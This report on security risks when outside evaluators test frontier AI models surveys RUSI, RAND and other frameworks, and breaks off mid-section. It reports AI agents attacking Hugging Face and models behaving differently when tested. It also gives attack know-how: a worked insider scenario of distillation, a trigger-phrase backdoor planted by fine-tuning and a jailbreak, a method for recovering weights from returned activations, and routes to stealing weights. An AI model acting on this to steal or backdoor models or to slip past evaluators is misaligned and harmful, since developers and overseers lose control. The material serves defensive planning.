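# Security threats in third-party AI evaluation: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation and jailbreaks

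## Outside evaluation of AI models and the four threats that come with access

Third-party evaluation is the assessment of an AI model by an organization other than its developer. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, so a customer sends text to the company's servers and gets text back but never holds the model. An outside evaluator often needs more than a customer gets. It may need the model before release, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, or documents about how the developer trained it. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service would also want these.

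In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper describes, among other risks, four things an attacker might do through an evaluator's access: steal the model (model theft), learn how to rebuild it (capability reconstruction), tamper with it (model manipulation), or get around its safeguards (jailbreak or safety bypass).

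### Who the evaluators are and what they test

Few organizations do this work. Hurel and colleagues name METR, a nonprofit that measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend; Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity; and AVERI, which audits for safety and security. Governments also have evaluators. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff and, by its own account, priority access to top models. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

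In a dangerous capability assessment, the evaluator tests whether a model could enable large-scale harm, such as a chemical weapon or an automated cyberattack, before the developer has put safety measures in place. A propensity assessment tests whether the model tends to deceive, flatter, sabotage or game its score without being told to. In safeguard testing, the evaluator attacks the model's protections to see whether they work. A human uplift evaluation measures what a malicious person could do in real life with the model's help.

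These tests require different versions of the same model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, an evaluator probing underlying capabilities may want a version with limited safety training, while one attacking the safeguards needs a version with representative safeguards. Some evaluators mostly check the developer's own work and may need documents more than access to the model. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's plan to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

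Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk lies in the procedures around the model. Participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 also said that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, so evaluators may have to look at a model's raw reasoning and internal representations as well as its answers (RUSI, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*).

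In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees who have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI and look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms.

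Critics find OpenAI's program too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The assessors still get much more access than a customer does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

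### The parts of a model that an evaluator may reach

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation uses billions of numbers, called weights, that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

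Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed, and researchers study them for signs of things the answer does not show. Log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. A token with a probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has about −4.6. A developer that returns log-probabilities with the text also reveals how likely other tokens were, so each query yields more information.

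Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to test how easily those refusals can be removed, or to draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes it refuse. A safety classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it recognizes as dangerous. A commercial product may therefore have both refusal training and classifiers, and a developer can remove one for an evaluator and keep the other.

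### How RUSI arrived at its taxonomy

The taxonomy came out of three online workshops held between October and December 2025: one on how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, one on the risks of particular kinds of access, and one on remedies. The workshops and individual consultations drew on 39 experts in total, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in January and February 2026. Google sponsored the project. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from Google and Google DeepMind, and from METR, AVERI, Irregular, the research group FAR.AI and the British AI company Faculty.

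Both the people who grant access and the people who ask for it contributed to the taxonomy. It is a structured summary of expert judgment, supported by published research and news reports, and is not based on a count of incidents. The recommendations don't suggest that funding from a developer led the taxonomy to exaggerate the dangers of access. The first one on RUSI's page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

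Hurel and colleagues consider only closed frontier models, before and after release, and leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. They cover evaluation companies and independent researchers, but exclude government regulators and law enforcement. This seems to exclude UK AISI too, which is part of the state though not a regulator. A ministry assessing the risks of its own testing will find the threats familiar, but the experts were not assessing tests run by governments.

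The full list has seven categories. Besides the four threats, it includes accidental exposure, which requires no attacker, and two conditions that make other attacks easier: stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Weaponization, the harm someone may do afterwards with what they obtained, is separate from these categories. RUSI also uses an access–risk matrix to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk.

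### The four threats in one evaluation

Suppose a university chemistry laboratory agrees to spend six weeks testing whether an unreleased model would help an untrained person make a toxic agent. The developer gives the laboratory a login to the release version with the classifiers on, a login to a helpful-only version, a fine-tuning tool, and a technical summary of how the developer filtered chemistry texts out of the training data. Eight people at the laboratory have access, and one of them secretly works for someone else.

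She starts with the ordinary login, which is enough for model theft. Along with the chemistry questions, she has a script send several hundred thousand others on programming, law and mathematics, and she saves the answers. A rival company trains its own model on them, a method known as distillation, and ends up with a model of similar abilities. If the developer had sent the weights to the laboratory, copying the files would have been faster and given the rival the same model. RUSI's definition, which refers to acquiring a "functional copy", covers both routes, though the phrase is slightly loose for a distilled model, which only resembles the original.

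Next she photographs the technical summary. It contains no weights, but a competent team could learn from it which data to keep, which to throw out and how to train the refusals, and with enough computers could build something similar. This is capability reconstruction, and it creates a dilemma because the laboratory cannot judge whether the filtering worked without learning how the developer did it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that such information can also bear on a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions.

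The fine-tuning tool lets her change the model itself. She adds some of her own examples to the laboratory's legitimate training data. In hers, an odd phrase comes before a question about weapons, and the model answers in full. This gives the altered version a backdoor, so it behaves normally until someone types the phrase. The harm from this model manipulation depends on where that version goes. The backdoor is removed if the developer keeps the version separate and deletes it when the six weeks are over, but every customer gets it if the tool reaches the version that the developer is about to release.

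Finally, she finds a wording that gets the release version to answer a question it should refuse, despite its classifiers. Finding such jailbreaks is part of her job when she tests safeguards. It becomes an attack if she hides the wording from the developer and sells it, or if she uses the answers. RUSI's category also includes prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. If the laboratory let the model read web pages, a stranger could plant instructions in one of them. The helpful-only version needs no jailbreak, because it will answer anyone who has the login. The developer therefore has to prevent misuse by controlling who has the login and what happens to the answers.

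| Threat | What does the attacker end up with? | Is the model changed? | Does the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A functional copy, from the weights or by distillation | No | Yes. The developer cannot recall the copy |
| Capability reconstruction | Enough knowledge to build the same model or a similar one | No | Yes. Nobody can take the knowledge back, though it may go out of date |
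| Model manipulation | A model that behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only on a trigger | Yes | Yes, for all later users, until the developer finds and reverses it |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Answers or actions that the safeguards should have prevented | No | Not in the model, where it ends with the session. The method works until the developer blocks it |

Hurel and colleagues use the questions about change and duration to separate manipulation from jailbreaking. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged for the next user, while manipulation changes it for everyone who uses it. The distinction is useful because a developer responds to a jailbreak with better safeguards but has to repair or discard a manipulated model. RUSI acknowledges that the categories overlap. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing requests has both manipulated it and bypassed its safety controls,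 and RUSI associates write access (the power to change a model's internals) with both threats.

### Deliberate attacks, mistakes and misbehaving models

The chemistry example is a case of what RUSI calls adversarial exploitation, in which people such as state-sponsored groups, criminals, competitors or insiders deliberately abuse access. Unintentional compromise is a security or operational failure without malice, which others may then exploit. In model misbehavior, the model acts against its developer's intentions because of its training or architecture, without an outside attacker causing it.

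The same loss can happen in each of these ways. If the laboratory's records of dangerous answers end up on the open internet, an employee may have sold them, a careless colleague may have left them in an unprotected folder, or the model may have sent them out itself, using tools and a network connection the laboratory had given it. Vetting staff would help prevent the sale but would do little to stop the model.

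RUSI concentrates on deliberate exploitation and unintentional compromise, and on what humans do to cause or worsen a breach, though it notes that model misbehavior can add to the risk. This was a reasonable way to keep the work manageable in late 2025, but it quickly became outdated. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boise State Public Radio attributes Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators to the alarm that followed. Anyone who uses the taxonomy now has to include the model itself as a possible cause of a breach.

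The evidence is also weak. Hurel and colleagues illustrate each threat with a real case but caution that their examples are "not necessarily specific to third-party evaluations", and most plainly come from other settings. The theft example is OpenAI's suspicion that its models were distilled by the Chinese company DeepSeek through mass querying, and the reconstruction example is the indictment of a former Google employee over trade secrets. The manipulation example is a criminal chatbot built on an open model, and the safety-bypass example is a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant. The example closest to an evaluation is an accidental exposure. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

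Some of the threats are hypothetical, according to RUSI, because the design of current models makes them feasible but no one has shown them in use. Developers also know more than they publish. There is no comprehensive framework for public incident reporting, so a breach could have happened during an evaluation without anyone beyond the developer and the evaluator hearing of it.

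## Describing the access granted and the attacker to plan for

Because so few incidents are publicly known, anyone approving an evaluation has to judge the risk from what the evaluator will be able to reach and who might abuse that access. Vague descriptions of access make this harder. For example, OpenAI promised its four assessors "deep access" in November 2026, but a reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether they will see weights, training records or just more versions of the model.

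### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three separate choices: which operations on the model the developer allows, what the developer tells the evaluator about the model, and how much time the evaluator gets. The paper was partly motivated by the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the developers that sign it to outside evaluation and asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

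With black-box access, the evaluator sends in text and reads the model's output. Charnock and colleagues also count access to helpful-only versions, checkpoints from different points in training, a switch that turns off the safety classifiers, and the raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before its answer) as black-box access. This level of access is enough for someone who wants a model's help with a weapon.

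Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some control over them. The evaluator may see the logits, which are the model's raw scores for each possible next token, or the log-probabilities computed from them. They may also see some activations, read the classifiers' outputs, or fine-tune the model on their own data.

Access to log-probabilities can make an evaluator's estimates much more precise. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the interface returns log-probabilities for any text submitted, the evaluator can submit that answer and calculate its probability from the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities in a single run. This only works for an answer the evaluator has worded in advance.

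White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter the activations and compute gradients, which show how much a chosen score would change if each weight changed slightly. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to reduce. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate assessments and carry the most serious security risks.

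Information about the model comes in four kinds: what went into the training data, how the developer deploys the model, what its internal tests found, and which safety measures protect it. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, minimal disclosure means yes-or-no assurances, as when OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Substantial disclosure includes methods and sample sizes. Comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts, which can show whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or poor testing. These may also contain details of particular pathogens, or weaknesses in the safeguards that a reader could exploit.

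The length of access is the choice that security discussions most easily overlook. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A short window leaves the evaluator little time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A long one takes up more of the developer's staff time, may delay a release and gives an attacker longer to work. An account limited to ten requests a minute, running around the clock, could make about 100,000 requests in a week and 1.7 million in four months.

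Model access, information and time can partly make up for one another. A developer worried about its training secrets might allow deeper operations on the model and share fewer documents. Access to log-probabilities saves time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the three are interchangeable. An evaluator with only black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor even with the entire training dataset, and an evaluator with only three days can make little use of a large set of documents.

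Charnock and colleagues combine the choices into three access levels and match these to the standards in the EU Code:

| | AL1 | AL2 (adds to AL1) | AL3 (adds to AL2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function |
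| Information | Topics kept out of or included in training, standing instructions to the model, assurances about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | Connections to tools and data, settings used when the model runs, detailed test methods | Dataset contents and curation, design of the software around the model, full internal reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
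| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, based on public information. They concede that the Code leaves room for disagreement and warn that following "best practice" doesn't guarantee compliance. They also say that a developer need not grant the same level of access on every dimension.

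The chemistry laboratory from the earlier example has access at three different levels. Its two logins, to the release version and the helpful-only version, are AL1, and its fine-tuning tool is AL2. The summary of how the developer filtered chemistry texts out of the training data is AL3 because it describes data curation, and six weeks of access (30 business days) is also AL3. If someone averaged these and wrote "AL2" on the form, it would not show that the laboratory has the summary, which is the document most useful for capability reconstruction.

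### What each kind of access exposes

Hurel and colleagues apply the same three levels to a finer list of seven access types. Their list separates reading the model's internals from changing them. It also adds the hardware and software around the model, including scaffolding, which is software that lets a model act, for instance by running code or browsing the web.

| Access type | Data it can expose | Where RUSI places it |
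|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Final and raw output, logits, chain of thought, patterns of refusal | AL1 for final output and refusals; AL2 for logits and raw chain of thought; AL3 for raw activations |
| Model internals (read) | Activations, weights, architecture | AL2 for selected activations and limited architecture details; AL3 for everything, including weights |
| Model internals (write) | Power to change activations, weights and safety controls | AL2 for fine-tuning; AL3 for full write access |
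| Configuration | System prompts (the model's standing instructions), environment settings | AL1 for basic documents; AL2 for prompts and settings; AL3 for the full configuration |
| Training and evaluation data | Training records and samples, test data and results, threat models | AL1 for minimal documents; AL2 for metadata and results; AL3 for full training data and threat models |
| Environment and scaffolding | Code execution, network access, login credentials, input and output filters | AL1 for basic access and filters; AL2 for code execution and credentials; AL3 for full infrastructure and network settings |
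| Compute and inference infrastructure | Server design, hardware, networks, power and cooling | AL2 for server settings; AL3 for the rest |

The list is most useful where it goes beyond what a developer would think of as "the model". Anyone who copies a credential that lets the model search a company's files can search them too. Even details of power and cooling help someone estimate how much hardware the model needs.

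The access levels can be misread because RUSI sorts some items differently from Charnock and colleagues. Raw chain of thought and system prompts are AL1 in one scheme and AL2 in the other. The difference at AL3 is more serious. RUSI's AL3 includes the weights, whereas Charnock and colleagues ask for full use of activations and gradients, which a developer can provide while keeping the weights on its own servers. Two parties could therefore agree to "AL3 access" when only one of them expects it to include handing over the weights.

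A real arrangement shows how little the label adds. In June 2026, METR listed what OpenAI had provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had API access (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting the model up as a coding agent and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

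METR's access to the model rates AL1 on the Charnock scale. On RUSI's scale, part of it rates AL2 because it includes the raw chain of thought. The list of what METR could access is clearer than either rating. For a security review, it would need only a few more entries: who can log in, whether they can change anything, which machines hold the transcripts, and when each permission ends.

### Structured access

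Structured access lets users perform selected operations on a model through an interface without receiving its weights. An ordinary API lets them send and receive text, and a developer can extend it to support methods that need deeper access.

An evaluator can inspect a model's internal computations and fine-tune it without ever receiving a file containing the model. Suppose they want to know whether the model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it. They send a question and ask for the activations at the twentieth layer, one of the model's successive stages of computation. The developer's server runs the model and returns the activations. To test fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads examples and a loss function. The server computes the gradients, updates a separate copy of the weights and gives the evaluator an address where they can query that copy.

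*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls the fullest version "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator can indirectly run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters (weights).

The protection is limited because the returned numbers contain information about the weights. Much of a language model consists of multiplications of the form y = Wx, where x is a list of input activations, W is a table of weights and y is the list of outputs. If the interface returns both x and y, and x has d entries, the evaluator can collect d sufficiently different examples and write the inputs as the columns of a square matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, so the evaluator can recover that layer's weights by computing W = YX⁻¹.

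If d is 4,096, this takes 4,096 examples, and each token of text supplies one, so a short document might be enough. An interface that returns every activation comes close to publishing the weights, although rounding introduces errors and a large model has many such tables. The developer therefore has to limit which layers an evaluator can read and how many numbers the server returns. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access to activations and gradients could let someone recover parameters, though they think APIs and on-site work reduce the danger in practice.

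The evaluator can't see which model the server is running, so a developer could connect them to a tamer one. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a digital signature or a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This helps only if the evaluator can be sure that the server is running the model from the file that was checked.

Stronger technical guarantees exist, but they weren't ready for the largest models when Tlaie and Farrell wrote. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, was far from practical for modern language models. Tlaie and Farrell were more hopeful about trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't inspect, but did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. A year later, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become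 more efficient and easier to operate. For now, structured access mostly depends on a narrow list of permitted operations, logs that someone reads, and accounts that expire.

### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the most secure format because the developer keeps full control over its systems. They also called it "currently unfeasible", since no international body could oversee it and governments might fear espionage. They allowed for voluntary visits in the meantime, and by the autumn of 2026 voluntary arrangements had gone well beyond visits.

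In OpenAI's earlier testing, outside evaluators worked at a greater distance from the company. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it gave outside groups secure access to early checkpoints so they could test long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking with their own methods. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that when OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

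The four agreements give quite different access, so the word "embedded" specifies little beyond where evaluators work. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can question checkpoints from the run and read its rollouts (records of what the model did) and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Within those bounds it sets its own priorities. It had asked for more in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports METR's view that evaluators should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee working on similar questions could. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

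Apollo Research has to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the initial stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of how it intervened in training.

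OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reports.

Apollo's terms also cover what it can publish. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules limit leaks through publication but do much less to prevent an assessor from leaking what they remember.

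Transluce can reach only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will use its own software to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, partly to monitor and debug training runs. In its announcement, OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so the arrangement looks more like contract work than an audit. An attacker inside Goodfire would still see model internals that few outsiders can.

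These arrangements have already made part of the January scale out of date. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no developer that had given more than 20 business days of access. Apollo now has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Goodfire's work on model internals seems likely to count as white-box access, depending on how much its software can read.

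Embedding evaluators keeps sensitive material on the developer's equipment, as with the METR staff who use Anthropic's hardware, so a break-in at the evaluator's office exposes less. But it also makes the evaluator an insider, who learns things about training that no file transfer would record. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several developers could inadvertently carry such knowledge between them. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

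Evaluators may use AI tools to read the developer's material, so an access record should name those tools and state where they run. Otherwise a tightly controlled document may pass through a system that nobody reviewed. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

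### Choosing the attacker to plan for

A developer can't defend every evaluation against every possible attacker, so it has to decide which attackers it intends to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, provides the usual scale, which rates attackers' operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. RAND describes each level by roughly the largest effort an attacker could put into a single operation.

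| Capacity | Typical attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
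| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND pairs these with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop an OC1 attacker, one at SL2 an OC2 attacker, and so on, although at the top two levels RAND refers to stopping most operations, not all. The attacker's budget grows by a factor of ten or a hundred with each level, so a company that has just reached SL3 is still far from able to stop a serious intelligence service.

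A security level describes the place where the material is held. If a developer at SL4 sends weights to a laboratory at SL1, a hobbyist may be able to steal them from the laboratory, however much the developer has spent on its own security. Structured and embedded access both avoid this by keeping the model within the developer's protected environment.

Because capacity doesn't include intent, Tlaie and Farrell add a scale of intentionality, which rates how far a threat depends on a motivated person, not how likely it is. The scale runs from I1, for events that can happen without anyone wishing harm, to I5, for events that need someone determined to bring them about.

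Three of their scenarios show the range of attackers. In the first (OC1 and I1), an evaluator accidentally posts an API key (a code that works like a password) publicly, and anyone who finds it can query the evaluation service. In the second (OC1 and I5), a disgruntled contractor with little technical capacity tries to sabotage the evaluation or leak information from it. In the third (OC5 and I5), a government program breaks into the evaluation systems, perhaps through flaws unknown to the software's makers, to steal weights or manipulate results.

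The extra scale is useful because it changes which defenses make sense. Vetting staff and threatening penalties might deter the contractor, but they do nothing about an accidentally posted key. Making keys expire after a day and work only from approved machines would help much more there. A foreign intelligence service won't care about the penalties and may get around the vetting, so the developer has to rely on keeping the weights out of its reach.

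Planners can also start from the RUSI framework by Hurel and colleagues, which names the main suspects for each threat. It lists states and competitors for model theft, and adds criminals and insiders for capability reconstruction and model manipulation. Leaving insiders out of the model theft entry is odd in a framework about access that developers grant on purpose, because an evaluator's employee may be the easiest way for a state or competitor to get the weights.

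### When access replaces skill

A diagram in the RUSI paper plots depth of access against attacker sophistication. The threats rise on both axes together, from operational failures through adversarial probing to structural exploitation, which includes stealing or altering the model. This makes sense for outsiders, who must defeat a model's protections to reach its internals and must be more capable when those protections are stronger.

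Ranking attackers by operational capacity (OC) is misleading for people who already have access. Suppose three people want the same weights from a developer whose systems are at security level 3 (SL3). The first is an outsider, who has to defeat defenses built to stop criminal syndicates and would probably need to be at OC4 or above. The second works for an evaluator with structured access. This person has a valid login and knows the system, but still has to break through the interface to reach the files. The third works for an evaluator that has been sent the files and can open them. If this person has a motive to steal the weights, they need only a storage drive.

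The threat depends on how far an attacker's present access is from what they want. Granting an evaluator access shortens that distance for the evaluator and for anyone who can impersonate them. Tlaie and Farrell rate phishing for evaluators' login details at only OC2, yet a successful attempt could give the attacker all the access those details allow. Hurel and colleagues partly account for this. Their diagram includes arrows for attackers who start with limited access and gain more, and they write that apparently low-risk access can enable something more serious. But a reader who uses the diagram to match deep access with sophisticated attackers will worry about foreign spies and overlook contractors.

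The capacity scale has a similar problem. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because it counts existing access as part of an attacker's capacity. Tlaie and Farrell follow RAND's levels but place their rogue contractor at OC1 because the contractor has few resources. Both placements are defensible, but someone who reads "OC1" in a planning document may conclude that basic security is enough, when the contractor is already past it. It is safer to record access and capacity separately, for instance "AL3 items, OC1, I5", and to ask what the contractor could do on an ordinary working day.

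Planning therefore has to cover at least two attackers. One is the strongest outsider the developer intends to stop, and this threat determines the security level for any place where weights or secret documents are kept. The other is an evaluator's employee of ordinary skill who decides to cheat, and this threat determines the limits on what a single account can copy or change without someone else's approval.

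AI may also be weakening the link between capacity and resources. RAND counted people, months and dollars, and an AI agent can now do some of the work those people would do. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and network penetration, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face without a human attacker behind them.

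Neither case shows how far up the scale an AI system can move an amateur. The criminal may already have been competent, and OpenAI's agents ran inside one of the best-equipped companies in the field, with resources few amateurs could match. But the cases do make it unsafe to assume that a person working alone can't do the work of a team.

The access granted for an evaluation increases the risk from a malicious insider. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator who wanted help with a cyberattack could ask the helpful-only version of the model. The same login would then give a contractor both a model to attack and help with attacking it. If the model under test is good at hacking, a developer would be wise to plan as though a technically weak insider could work at OC2 or OC3, and to keep the helpful-only version on a network from which neither the insider nor the model can reach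 the weights.

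## Model theft by copying the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also run the model without the controls the developer applies on its own servers.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cap the number of requests, read them, and close accounts that look suspicious. A thief with a copy can send as many requests as their hardware allows, and nobody else sees them. The copy may not include the safety classifiers, since they are separate programs, and the thief can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests. The thief can also search the copy for weaknesses and use them against the original.

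RAND names only two other things the thief needs, computing power and the model's architecture. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, so running it takes at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a company. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because many engineers need to know it and one of them could memorize it. A thief might also infer it from the weights. An evaluator who receives a working copy of the model already has the architecture.

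### Routes to the weights

RAND used published cases and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways an attacker could access a model's weights, grouped into nine classes. The list covers attacks on developers in general, and the right-hand column below applies it to evaluations.

| Class | Routes | What an evaluation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Evaluators' test programs running close to the model |
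| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | More accounts, some used on machines the developer doesn't manage |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Little, unless the developer builds a new login system for evaluators |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Copies held by the evaluator, and special entrances made for the evaluation |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | The evaluator's machine-learning software, and large numbers of queries |
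| Hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Connections between the two organizations |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | A second building to guard, or visitors in the first |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | The evaluator as a new vendor, with suppliers of its own |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | More people to bribe, threaten or plant |

An evaluation can put the weights at risk in three places. If the evaluator holds a copy, the developer's security no longer protects it. In a shared research environment, where several teams run experiments on the same machines, a wrong setting alone can expose data to people outside the evaluation. An inference server, which runs the model and returns its answers, must hold the weights in usable form while exchanging data with the outside world. Structured access avoids giving the evaluator a copy but still needs the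 inference server.

RAND's experts judged that eight of the 38 routes were feasible for leading state agencies but not for criminals or insiders, which suggests that most of the routes don't require a state. These estimates assume a target with only basic security, so a well-defended developer would be harder to steal from. The experts disagreed about some of the more unusual routes but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

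### Two leaks through people with permission

Meta's LLaMA model leaked by an easier route in 2023. Meta approved the researchers who received the model but, according to a letter from two US senators cited by Hurel and colleagues, released it without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model". Someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which takes no hacking skill once a person has the files.

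"Accidental exposure" describes Meta's part, since Meta didn't intend to publish the weights, but whoever uploaded them probably did so on purpose. A developer that treats the case purely as an accident might respond by improving its storage settings, which would not have stopped a recipient from sharing the files.

In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral began circulating online under the name Miqu. RAND cites a press report that Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, which reportedly came from an employee of a customer with early access. Here too, the person seems to have needed only to have permission to hold the files and be willing to pass them on.

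The Miqu and LLaMA leaks are the closest public precedents for a developer considering sending weights to an evaluator. In both cases the developer chose who received the model but could not control what happened to it afterwards. However, Miqu leaked through a customer, and LLaMA went to researchers under a much looser arrangement than a modern evaluation.

### How long the weights take to move

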